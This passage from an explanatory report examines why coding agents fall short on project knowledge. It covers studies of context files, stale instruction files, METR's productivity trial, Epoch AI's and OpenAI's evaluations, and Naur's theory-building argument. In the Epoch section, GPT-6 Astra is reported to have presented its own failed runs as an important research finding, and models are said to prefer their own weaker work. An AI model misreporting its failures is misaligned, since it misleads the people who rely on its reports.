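Khatri then inspected attempts that failed only one to four tests, and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge. In one opshin task, the agent built a whole optimisation but introduced a bug. In another, it knew the rule it had to apply but connected the check wrongly. In a Firebase task, 109 tests passed and one failed. The software had to renew its login token before it expired, but the agent's code waited for a request to fail and then retried.

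To test this explanation, Khatri reran the Firebase task and one of the opshin tasks with both agents. Codex failed all 18 runs, whatever context it had. Claude Code never solved the opshin task. It solved the Firebase task in two of three runs without context, one of three with constant context, and none of three with context on demand.

The reruns show that these particular files did not contain what the agents needed, but they can't rule out that a different file would have. If the Firebase description didn't ask for early renewal, the agent may have lacked a requirement that one line of text might have supplied. Khatri leaves open whether a file written for a specific task would help.

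#### A warning that changed how an agent worked

The opshin file includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the suite an average of 3.67 times per run without this warning, 2.44 times with the file always in the prompt, and 1.67 times with context on demand. Its average run became about ten minutes shorter. Codex took the same time in every condition.

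Khatri found this pattern after the fact, in a handful of tasks, so it could be due to chance. But it is plausible, because an agent can learn how slow the tests are only by running them, and it forgets this when the session ends.

#### How little the result rules out

An experiment's power is the chance that it would detect an effect of a given size if the effect were real. Khatri calculated it by simulating the experiment many times:

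| True effect of context on the pass rate | Chance of detecting it with 17 tasks and 3 runs each |
|---|---|
| 30 points | 57% |
| 15 points | 13% |

Even if context files raised the pass rate from 55% to 85%, this experiment would fail to detect the improvement more than 40% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect 80% of the time would take 120 to 200 tasks. The 2.4-point effect that Gloaguen and colleagues measured for developers' files would be too small for this experiment to detect.

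Khatri also calculates that any effect is smaller than 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex, but calls this a description of the data, not a firm limit. Most tasks had the same result in nearly every run, so the differences between conditions were close to zero and the calculated range was narrow. Tasks that an agent always solves or always fails can't show whether context helps.

Khatri attributes the earlier disagreement to tasks that are borderline for one agent but hopeless or trivial for another, as 6 of the 15 shared tasks were. That is a useful warning for anyone designing such a study, but the two earlier studies disagreed less than Khatri assumes. Khatri treats Gloaguen and colleagues' work as a study of Claude models, although three of their four agents ran other models. Lulla and colleagues didn't measure correctness, so the two studies never disagreed about it.

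### Notes from earlier tasks

Agents can also write their own context. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Context Bench* (unrelated to the ContextBench selections of needed code), tested whether notes from one task help with a related one. They had Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt a set of older tasks and kept the full record of each attempt, along with its closing summary. The agent then attempted 99 new tasks whose issues or pull requests were linked to the old ones:

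| What the agent received | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 of 99 |
| All the full records, to search as it liked | 26 of 99 |
| The right full record | 27 of 99 |
| All the summaries, to search as it liked | 22 of 99 |
| The right summary | 34 of 99 |

A summary of about 217 tokens helped the agent more than a full record of about 25,600 tokens, but only when the researchers chose the summary. When the agent searched the summaries itself, it found the right one for 36% of the tasks and solved fewer tasks than it did with no notes. Specialised memory tools did somewhat better, and the agent solved 30 tasks with the best one.

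The gain of eight tasks is probably an overestimate. When Zhu and colleagues gave the right summaries to five agents on all 376 related tasks, each agent improved by only one to five points. In nearly a third of these tasks, one pull request had resolved both the task's issue and the older one, so some summaries may have described much of the solution. The researchers also kept notes from failed attempts, which could mislead an agent but would also be present in everyday use.

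The notes contain what an agent learned from the repository, so a new agent could in principle have found it all itself. They save effort and sometimes point to the right place. They would include a colleague's unwritten knowledge only if somebody had told the earlier agent.

### Information that the code already contains

The experiments look more consistent when sorted by what they supplied:

| Information supplied | Could an agent have found it in the repository? | Result |
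|---|---|---|
| Generated context files (Gloaguen and colleagues) | Yes | No gain, except where other documentation was missing |
| Developers' context files (Gloaguen and colleagues) | Mostly | 2.4 points more, possibly by chance |
| Developers' context files (Lulla and colleagues) | Mostly | Faster runs, correctness not measured |
| Context files and wiki pages (Khatri) | Mostly | No measurable change in pass rates |
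| Summaries of related tasks (Zhu and colleagues) | Mostly | One to eight points more if somebody picks the right one |
| Design rules from review discussions (Yu and colleagues) | No | Five to six points fewer patches that broke a rule |
| Full client requirements (SWE-Clar) | No | From 6% to 75% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Rules of invented libraries (Mohammadi and colleagues) | No | From no successful attempts to nearly all |

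Information that an agent could not have found had the largest effects, although it helped little in Yu and colleagues' study. The tasks in the bottom two rows were nearly impossible without the information, so those rows show the most it can help. In SWE-CoWork, where the assignments were much larger, the full requirements raised pass rates by only 16 points.

Contrary to this pattern, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* that random rules and rules chosen by experts each improved an agent's performance by 13.8 points. The rules that helped were prohibitions, such as a rule against refactoring unrelated code. Random rules contain no information about the project, so part of the benefit of a context file may come from making the agent more cautious. In an experiment that compares a project's own file only with no file, this effect would look like the value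 of project knowledge.

### Specifications and design records

Some teams write down much more than a context file holds. In specification-driven development, people and agents agree on a written specification and a plan before the agent writes any code. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners and studied 266 repositories that use the method. They point out that most of the evidence for it comes from companies that sell the tools. They also found that implementation details may help the agent but go out of date quickly.

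*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) is a case study of one such process in Claude Code. The user approved every stage, a second agent checked each document against a list of known defects, and the agent writing the code could change only the files listed in its task. The agents completed 288 of 581 planned tasks this way. Because the study covers a single workflow, it can't show whether they would have done better or worse without the specifications.

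The payments agent didn't know why the team chose one solution and rejected another. A design record contains that information, whereas a specification states what the code should do. Ghimire and Damian cite an experiment in which a language model's code matched the intended design better when the model had an architecture document. But projects rarely keep design records, because writing them takes time and the benefit comes much later.

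*GADR* (2026) describes an agent that writes decision records from meeting transcripts. Senior developers listed 23 decisions in five transcripts, and the agent's 17 records covered about 18 of them. It did best when somebody stated the decision outright. Sometimes it recorded a tentative idea as a decision, which could be worse than no record, since a later agent would treat the idea as settled. A transcript contains only what people mention, and nobody at the payments company has had a reason to bring up the 200,000-euro limit in a meeting.

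### When the written rules are wrong

Written instructions help only if agents follow them. Voria and colleagues turned instructions from context files into small programs that check whether a change complies, and ran them on 6,541 commits by agents in 268 projects. Agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others essentially never.

The opposite problem arises when agents obey a file that is out of date. Mohammadi and colleagues had already found that agents preferred a written standard to the code around them. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, repeated the test with newer models on 40 small projects in which the file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another. Agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly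 still followed the file. Codex changed working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those this broke the project's original tests.

Xu and Wu trace this to how harnesses deliver the text. The context file reaches the model as an instruction, while code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to give less authority so that text hidden in a file can't take control of the agent. Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instructions, telling the agent to follow the existing code whenever the documentation disagrees with it. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and all tests passed.

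In all of these projects, the file was wrong and the code was right. The reverse is often true in real projects, as Ghimire and Damian found when they checked context files from 3,346 open-source projects against the code. Only about 2% of the statements about where files are were actually wrong, a rate similar to that of introductory files written for people. But of 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, the code already broke 33 (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of these stayed broken. Such rules often describe the design a team is working towards. For example, "Do not use this date library, we are replacing it" conflicts with the existing code on purpose, and an agent with Xu and Wu's sentence in its instructions might keep using the old library.

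Software can enforce some of these rules. *The Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) proposes blocking any merge in which the dependencies between parts of the code differ from those in the specification. The check compares the specification with the imports in the code, so in the payments example it would miss the bookkeeping service, which receives a message and imports nothing.

The facts that an agent most needs from a context file aren't in the code, so nobody can check them against it. If the bank starts to recognise reference numbers next year, or the finance team doubles the daily limit, the file will be wrong but every test will still pass. Somebody who knows about the change has to remember to update the file.

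## How do agents compare with engineers who know the project?

An engineer who has worked on a project for years knows many of the facts that agents lack, and would notice when a context file went out of date. Most published comparisons instead compare an agent with a skilled person who is new to the project, or engineers who use agents with engineers who don't. Agents now match skilled newcomers on some kinds of work but still fall short of the standard that experienced staff apply. Whether a team works faster with agents seems to depend largely on how much time its experienced members spend explaining and checking.

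### A newcomer, a veteran and a team

Suppose the marketplace company gives the retry job to an engineer who joined on Monday. She knows no more about the bank than an agent does, and she needs a day to read code that an agent can search in minutes. But her colleagues know the project, and one of them may mention the bank's habits when he hears what she is doing.

An engineer with five years at the company took part in the review that rejected automatic retries, and would never write the job with them. He may not know the finance team's daily limit, but he knows who tops up the payout account and would probably talk to them before sending extra money through it.

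The company can also have the veteran work with an agent. He knows to add one sentence to the request, telling the agent to check the bank statement before it resends anything. The agent writes the code, and he reviews it.

Comparisons with newcomers tend to favour agents. In CoworkerBench's simulated workdays, the average agent did better on nearly everything than professionals who were new to those workplaces. Agents compare less well with people who know a project. In METR's study, maintainers would have merged patches by their projects' own developers about three times as often as patches by agents from 2024 and 2025.

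Neither result shows what happens when an engineer who knows a project well starts using AI. METR tested that directly in 2025.

### METR's 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

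The trial worked like this:

1. Each developer listed real issues that they wanted to work on, and forecast how long each one would take with AI and without it.
2. A simulated coin flip then assigned each issue to one of two conditions. In one, the developer could use any AI tool, or none if it seemed unhelpful. In the other, generative AI was off limits.
3. The developers did the work, usually recorded their screens, and submitted a pull request for the normal review.
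4. They reported the time they had spent, including time on changes that reviewers requested.

The developers completed 246 issues, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The measure was

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

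so a negative result means that AI saved time. The table applies each forecast, and the result, to an issue that would take 100 minutes without AI:

| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

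The developers expected to save 24%, took 19% longer, and afterwards still believed that they had saved 20%.

Because the issues were randomly assigned, the slowdown is unlikely to come from developers using AI on their hardest work. By chance, the issues in the AI condition were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The raw times were 34% longer with AI, and Becker and colleagues adjusted for this difference in difficulty to arrive at 19%. They got similar results with other ways of measuring and calculating the effect.

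The trial was small and covered only developers who knew their projects well. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed about as much as the others. The developers also split large issues into pieces of two hours or less, so the trial included few of the long jobs that people now give to agents.

### Why the tools slowed down people who knew the code

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it when it didn't help. The projects were large and complex, and the tools' output was unreliable. The other two concern knowledge of the project.

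The developers already knew how to do much of the work, and AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they rated as more familiar. One said that on a specialised part of the code he maintained, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". The tools could save a lot of time on unfamiliar work. A developer who had never used Git hooks, which are programs that run automatically at points such as before a commit, estimated that the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another learned from Cursor about a helper function in their own project's tests that they hadn't known existed.

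The tools also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer compared AI to a new contributor who picks the wrong place to make an edit. Another knew that a certain line had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility. "The model doesn't know the data", the developer said, and this knowledge was very hard to supply as context.

A simple calculation shows how familiarity can turn a useful tool into a slow one. Suppose a developer first tries the tool, and does the job by hand if the result is unusable:

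expected time with AI = *D* + *p* × *T*

where *D* is the time for describing the job, waiting and checking the result, *p* is the chance that the result is unusable, and *T* is the time the job takes by hand. Using AI saves time when *p* is below 1 − *D* ÷ *T*.

If *D* is one hour and 60% of results are unusable, the newcomer, who needs eight hours to write the retry job by hand, can expect to spend 1 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.8 hours with AI, saving more than two hours. The veteran needs only two hours by hand, so his expected time with AI is 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.2 hours, which is 10% longer. If only 20% of results were unusable, his expected time with AI would be 1.4 hours, and he would save time too.

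The newcomer's advantage is probably smaller than this, because she would take longer to check the code and might accept a version that pays sellers twice. Checking took effort even for the experts in METR's study, who accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters of them said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

The evidence for the five explanations is weaker than the evidence for the slowdown. It comes from interviews, surveys and comparisons within a small sample, and Becker and colleagues call it suggestive. They also warn that the slowdown may not occur on small new projects or for people working on unfamiliar code.

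### What METR's later work changed

The trial tested tools that are now more than a year and a half old, so the 19% is best read as a historical figure. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes METR's attempt to update it, a February 2026 follow-up that included both the original developers and new recruits. METR warned of selection effects in the new recruits' results and called those results "very weak evidence".

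A study has a selection effect when its people or tasks differ from those outside it. A trial like METR's requires developers to do randomly chosen tasks without AI. Developers who rely on AI most may refuse to take part, leaving volunteers for whom it makes less difference. Becker and colleagues listed this risk in 2025, when fewer developers depended on agents. As more developers depend on them, the experiment gets harder to run and misses the people who may gain the most. The February results therefore don't provide a reliable newer figure to replace the 19%.

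The trial's clearest lasting result is that the developers misjudged how fast they were working. This is a reason to be careful with any survey in which engineers estimate how much time AI saves them, including surveys from the companies that build the models.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI instead asked whether a model's work would be acceptable from an employee. The idea started with Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, who tried to automate his own job in February 2026 and found that AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the larger version from October. Epoch's staff regularly do the tasks it used, which fall into five categories, including planning research projects and designing graphics. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would.

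For each task, Epoch wrote a rubric, a list of points on which it would judge an employee's work, and people graded the results by hand:

score = rubric points met ÷ all rubric points

A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in October, with 65% each. Hong and colleagues don't interpret this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have earned the easier points. Also, every result would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it. Epoch dropped one task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

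*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers six models, including two newer ones. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models analysed a data center at the level Epoch would expect from a contractor, who is a skilled outsider.

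The failures had several causes, and only some of them involve knowledge that is specific to Epoch:

- In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the answers too tightly, so 22% of the runs returned no answer at all. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Any careful researcher could have caught this without knowing anything about Epoch.
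- For a graphic, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a cluttered chart with too much information. An Epoch designer made a simple one. Fable 5.1 had the information but didn't work out from the examples what Epoch's designers would leave out.
- In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.
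- The models preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent that prefers its own cluttered chart won't improve it by checking it again.

Adding a style guide to the prompt might help with the chart, but the examples already contained the style. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work that requires judgement. Similarly, coding agents pass the tests more often than they satisfy the maintainers.

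Epoch is one small organisation grading by its own taste, and most of its tasks are research and communication, not changes to a large codebase. The employee standard may also be stricter than it sounds, because an employee's first draft might fall short of 100% too. When METR showed maintainers the gold patches again, they rejected about a third.

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI has much more data, because its researchers hand agents real work every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates how often agents finish such work without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

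| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Over seven months, the share of the shorter tasks that agents finished alone doubled, and the share of the longer tasks nearly tripled. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate to agents, which could explain some of the rise. If researchers learned which tasks agents handle well and stopped delegating the others, the success rate would rise even with the same model.

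The figures also don't compare agents with people. A new employee would need help with many of these tasks too, but OpenAI's estimates cover only how much help agents need. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI reported in September that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. Agents mostly wrote code, ran evaluations, fixed infrastructure and watched experiments, and did little high-level planning.

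#### Does success depend on project knowledge?

The success rate varies much more with the type of work than with its length. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models and serve their answers to users.

Project knowledge may explain part of this difference. Serving code is shared by many teams and has to be fast on particular hardware, so a change that looks correct in one file can slow down or break something elsewhere. Agents struggle with such dependencies in every benchmark that covers them. By contrast, an agent that monitors a training run, the long process in which a model learns from data, has most of the evidence in front of it in logs and charts.

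But monitoring depends on project knowledge too. A sudden jump in the error may signal a problem, or the team may have expected it because they changed the data the night before. If agents succeed 79% of the time, either they rarely need such facts or OpenAI's researchers have written them down where agents can read them.

Length can't easily account for a difference of 54 points. In October, agents did 11 points worse on the longer range of tasks than on the shorter one, so the serving tasks would have to be much longer than the monitoring tasks to explain the gap. The nature of the work is a stronger rival explanation. A monitoring agent has to notice a problem and report it, while an agent that writes serving code has to produce something that works, runs fast and fits the existing system, which is harder even for an engineer who knows everything about the project. People may also give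 agents only routine monitoring but some of the hardest serving code.

In SWE-CoWork, the simulated software company, giving GPT-6 Astra all the requirements removed about 43% of its failed tests. If full information also removed 43% of the failures on serving code, the success rate would rise from 25% to about 57%, still 22 points below the rate for monitoring. This is a very rough estimate of how much knowledge could matter, and the true figure could be quite different, because failed tests are not the same as failed tasks and knowing the requirements is only part of knowing a project.

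OpenAI could test whether the serving tasks depend on project knowledge by giving them to engineers who have just joined and to engineers who have worked on the system for years. If the veterans finished most of the tasks and equally skilled newcomers didn't, project knowledge would be the likely reason. If both groups struggled, the tasks would be hard even for engineers who know the system.

#### How much researchers value the agents

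OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff. The question was hypothetical, and the developers METR studied overestimated how much AI had helped them even right after using it. Still, researchers willing to give up that much would have to be enormously wrong for the agents to be worthless. In October, the median researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000 worth a day.

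OpenAI itself says that people are still central to AI development, as Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports.

### Microsoft's move from Python to Rust

*Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (2026), Microsoft's own account by Bas Brekelmans, one of the engineers, describes a team in which agents write most of the code and engineers provide most of the judgement. Copilot Cowork carries out multi-step office work for users. A small team started with an empty repository in January 2026 and released the product worldwide about four and a half months later. The team then rewrote the runtime, which executes the work, from Python to Rust while customers were using the product. Python is quick to write, but Rust usually runs much faster and catches many memory errors before a program starts.

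The work was divided as follows, according to Brekelmans:

| Agents | Engineers |
|---|---|
| Wrote most of the code | Wrote the specifications |
| Proposed changes | Set the architecture and the security boundaries, and decided what agents could do |
| Reviewed every change, alongside automated checks | Reviewed the riskier changes and their effects on the running product |
| | Settled cases in which the checks or the reviewing agents disagreed |

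On October 21, nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests into the main version of the product's backend. That is about 135 each, or one every four and a half minutes in a ten-hour day, so they can't have read most of them closely. They influenced most changes earlier, through the specifications and the checks.

Brekelmans describes six practices behind this way of working. The team specifies work carefully, runs agents within clear boundaries, tests its own checks, preserves what it learns, organises the code so that agents can work on many parts at once, and limits how long automated loops can run. He presents the move to Rust as the project that tested all six together. Three of them deal directly with missing project context. A specification adds the engineers' intentions to the task, the next agent can use preserved lessons, and an agent working on well-separated code needs to know less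 about the rest of the system.

Agents are also better suited to rewriting a program in another language than to most other work. The old program shows in detail what the new one should do, and a team can run both on the same input and compare the results. An agent that moved the payments service to Rust could learn this way that the service never resends an order, but not whether that was a decision or an omission. The old program also doesn't show which of its quirks customers depend on, or how much risk is acceptable while they are using it. The table lists decisions like these on the engineers' side.

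These nine engineers were also unusual because their project was less than a year old. Its history was short, and the team that had made the decisions was still there to explain them. METR's developers worked on projects about ten years old with hundreds of contributors. A team that inherits a project like that would first have to recover the kind of knowledge that Microsoft's engineers had from the beginning.

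Microsoft sells Copilot Cowork and other AI tools, and it had no second team doing the same work without agents. The number of pull requests is also a weak measure of work done, because a team can split one change into ten requests. The account does show that a small group of engineers who know their system can direct a very large number of agents. A comparison would be needed to establish how much time this saved and how many faults reached customers.

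### What happens across many teams

*Vibe Coding* also summarises data from Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering work. Faros tracked 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams up to May 2026, and its data show a downside that the Microsoft account can't. Individual developers kept their gains in output, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains.

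More code naturally brings more bugs per developer. It less easily explains the rise in incidents per pull request, because that rate already accounts for the number of changes. Larger pull requests could explain some of the rise. Faros didn't randomly assign teams to use AI, so other changes at these companies may also have contributed.

An earlier comparison found the same gap between developers' impressions and measured results. In a 2025 survey by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, most developers said AI had made them more productive, while Faros's data showed that reviews were taking much longer.

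A veteran's knowledge matters most in code review, and few people on a team remember why the bank's orders must never go out twice. If agents triple the number of changes to the payments service, those people have to review three times as many or let more through unread. The extra reviewing uses up the time that agents save, but if changes go through unread, the people most likely to stop the retry job may never see it.

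## Are these gaps fundamental or temporary?

The few engineers who remember why the bank's orders must never go out twice can review only so many changes. A company that relies on them has good reason to ask whether agents will eventually need less of their help. People who call the gap fundamental usually have one of three claims in mind:

- No system can act on information that it never received.
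- Agents lack access to the meetings, chats and colleagues from which engineers learn about a project.
- Agents that have the information still fail to keep track of it and build on it.

Agents lack some of the information they need and always will, but the same is true of people. What either can access depends mostly on what companies choose to record and share. The serious dispute is about whether agents can use what they learn and accumulate it over months. Current models do this badly, and informed people disagree about how long that will last.

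### When the facts are missing

Suppose two companies have identical repositories and both ask an agent to retry failed payments. One company's bank recognises reference numbers and ignores a repeated order, but the other's pays again. The agent receives the same text from both companies, so it has no basis for treating them differently. If it simply resends the orders, this works for the first company, but the second pays some sellers twice.

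This puts a ceiling on guessing. If *p* is the share of such companies whose bank recognises reference numbers, then

best possible success rate by guessing = the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*

When *p* is 70%, an agent that has to guess can be right at most 70% of the time, however capable its model. The same limit applies to a new engineer who isn't allowed to ask anybody.

An agent that doesn't know how the bank behaves can still ask, or write a job that checks the bank statement before resending anything. That job is safe with either bank, though it gives one company a little unnecessary work. A better model can't deduce the bank's behavior either, but it is more likely to notice that its plan depends on it. So ability matters even when information is missing, unless there is no safe option. The scikit-learn warning is one such exception, because caution would not have led an agent to its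 exact wording.

Missing facts explain only some of the failures. Once somebody supplied those facts, agents in SWE-Clar mostly succeeded, but agents in SWE-CoWork finished no additional assignments.

### Access to people and records

A new engineer picks up context from meetings, team chat and overheard conversations, while an agent gets only what somebody has connected to its harness. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued in his newsletter Interconnects in 2025 that this lack of context is the main reason models seem unable to learn a job. He knew of nobody who had thoroughly digitised the context of their work in a form that a model could easily read. Everything he had published in the newsletter came to only about 500,000 tokens, by GPT-5 Pro's estimate. That would have fitted into an existing model's context window, but he had never tried giving it to one.

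Lambert called learning on the job "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". In Lambert's view, a model with enough memory, computing power and access to a person's records will behave as if it had learned, without any change to the model itself. Lambert expected context management to improve in 2026 and models to seem to adapt rapidly in about 2027.

If Lambert is right, agents should improve sharply when they get full access to a project's records and people, but so far they haven't. Agents with a project's complete message history finished about 5% of the requests in the takeover study, and Claude Opus 5.5 obtained only 64% of what its simulated colleagues knew, although it could message any of them. These results suggest that access alone isn't enough. They are weaker evidence about what a well-built system could do by 2027, because the studies used ordinary harnesses and Lambert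 was describing systems designed to select and connect the right records.

Better connections also can't speed up some kinds of learning. The software engineer Edward Yang, who blogs as ezyang (2026), imagines a team taking on a model as it would a developer. The model reads code, talks to people and slowly builds up an understanding of the project. Yang expects it to run into the same bottlenecks as a person, because nobody can learn from releasing a feature until they have released it. At the payments company, nobody will find out whether the bank's statement is late on public holidays until the next one comes, however fast the model is.

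Some information will also stay off limits to agents for reasons unrelated to AI. A company may not want an agent to read its legal correspondence or its discussions about individual employees, even if these contain the reason for a design decision.

### Naur's argument that a program lives in its builders' understanding

The best-known argument for a lasting gap is decades older than coding agents. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur claimed that the main product of programming is the theory programmers build of how a program deals with the part of the world it serves. The code and documents are secondary. Naur took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person who has a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

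Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular machine. One team, group A, had built a compiler that worked very well. Another team, group B, wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer, and signed a contract for help. The story then went like this:

1. Group B received the full program text with annotations, a large amount of written discussion about the design, and personal advice from group A.
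2. Group B worked out how to add the new features and sent its proposals to group A for review.
3. In several major cases, the proposals ignored facilities that the compiler already had, although the documentation discussed them at length. Group B wanted to add patches that would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the design.
4. Group A saw this at once and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure.
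5. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without any guidance from group A. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but haphazard additions had made it ineffective.

The other example is a factory monitoring system with about 200,000 lines of code in each installation. The programmers who installed and repaired it had worked on it full time for years, since it was being designed. They relied on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. The programmers who ran individual installations had documentation and the producer's full guidance, but regularly ran into problems because they misunderstood the documentation. The experienced group could solve these problems easily.

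According to Naur, people who have the theory of a program can do three things that its documents can't do for them. They can say which part of the world each part of the program corresponds to, justify why each part is the way it is, and see how a new demand fits in by recognising its resemblance to something the program already does. Naur held that nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules, just as nobody can write down the criteria for recognising a face or a tune.

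In Naur's view, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it keeps running, because nobody can change it intelligently any more. He called it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from the documentation alone, so a newcomer has to work closely with people who already have it. If no such people are left, he advised the new team to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh, which would probably cost no more than reviving it.

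#### What Naur's view predicts about agents

An agent that works only from files is in group B's position, but without the advice group B received. On Naur's view, its changes would work but fit the design badly, extra documents would help only a little, and the program would get worse with each change. Much of the evidence fits this view. METR's maintainers rejected many patches that passed the tests, design rules and context files helped agents little or not at all, and agents' code became more tangled over successive changes. The payments agent made the same mistake as group B when it wrote its own function for finding the next banking day, although the project already had one.

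High test scores aren't evidence against Naur's argument, because tests check what a program does. A programmer can usually make the same change in many ways that all behave correctly, and Naur said that only someone who has the theory of the program can tell which ones fit the program.

The FrontierCode scores are harder to reconcile with Naur's view, because maintainers wrote the criteria. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores on version 2.0 of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 32.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. These models never worked alongside the maintainers and had only the code, a short description and general guidelines. If only close contact could convey a project's design, a score near 50% would be hard to explain. A good part of the theory must be recoverable from the text, at least in well-kept open-source projects.

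Naur's evidence also consists of stories about people. Group B's programmers were motivated professionals who had trouble because they came from outside. The argument shows that newcomers lack something documents don't supply. It shows a lack specific to machines only if an agent can't learn the way Naur recommends for newcomers, by working beside people who already know the program.

### Knowledge that nobody can put into words

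Naur's point about faces and tunes leads to a broader argument from tacit knowledge. Experts can't fully express what they know, so documents leave some of it out, and a system that learns from documents can't acquire the missing part.

The last step of the argument is the weak one. Nobody can state rules for recognising a face, but software recognises faces well because engineers train it on examples rather than giving it rules. Naur was arguing against the belief that programmers could work by following a method, and his argument against rules is good, but it leaves open whether a system could learn the same resemblances from enough examples.

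Naur also wrote that the theory is inextricably bound to human beings, but the definition he borrowed from Ryle doesn't support that. Ryle's test is whether someone is able to do the work, explain it and answer questions about it, and an agent could in principle pass. SWE Atlas measures something close to this with questions about how a codebase works. The best model fully answered 40.8% of them, which looks like partial understanding.

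Barn and Clark, two software researchers who examined Naur's argument in 2011, object on different grounds. They argue that a program can have several theories, and that people must be able to state these theories separately from the program. Otherwise a team could find out whether it had understood the requirements only by building the system, which is too late. At the payments company, the finance team has one understanding of payouts and the programmers have another, and neither is the complete theory that an agent would have to copy. But Barn and Clark are describing good practice, which teams don't always follow. Nobody stated the finance team's limit of 200,000 euros, although it would have been easy to do so.

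Learning from examples also has a drawback, and the argument from tacit knowledge is strongest here today. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describes a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist thought AI would struggle with one part of her work, deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy.

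Patel thinks both were right. Somebody could train a model to recognise macrophages in slides prepared this laboratory's way, then train it again for the laboratory's next small task, but the effort would never be worth it. Human workers are valuable because they pick up such things without a special training programme. A software team has hundreds of these local habits, each with only a handful of examples, and some change every year.

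### Do agents learn on the job?

Patel (2025) had made the general argument earlier, in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work. Patel's complaint was that language models don't improve with practice. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy up transcripts and pick out clips from the podcast, and rated the results five out of ten. A human editor who started at that level would get better, but the model didn't, so Patel still hired a person.

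The essay compares this to teaching the saxophone. A student plays one note badly and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the instructions and tries to play a difficult piece. No student learns to play this way, however good the instructions become.

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares a model to the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and has to rely on notes. To add knowledge to the model itself, developers have to retrain it on the old material together with the new, which is slow and expensive.

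Models adapt within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its suggestions for the first four paragraphs were bad, but after Patel rewrote the text and explained the changes, the next suggestions were good. The model lost what it had learned when the session ended. Patel saw a similar loss in programming. After a long conversation, Claude Code would often undo an optimisation they had worked hard on, because the reason for it was missing from the compacted summary.

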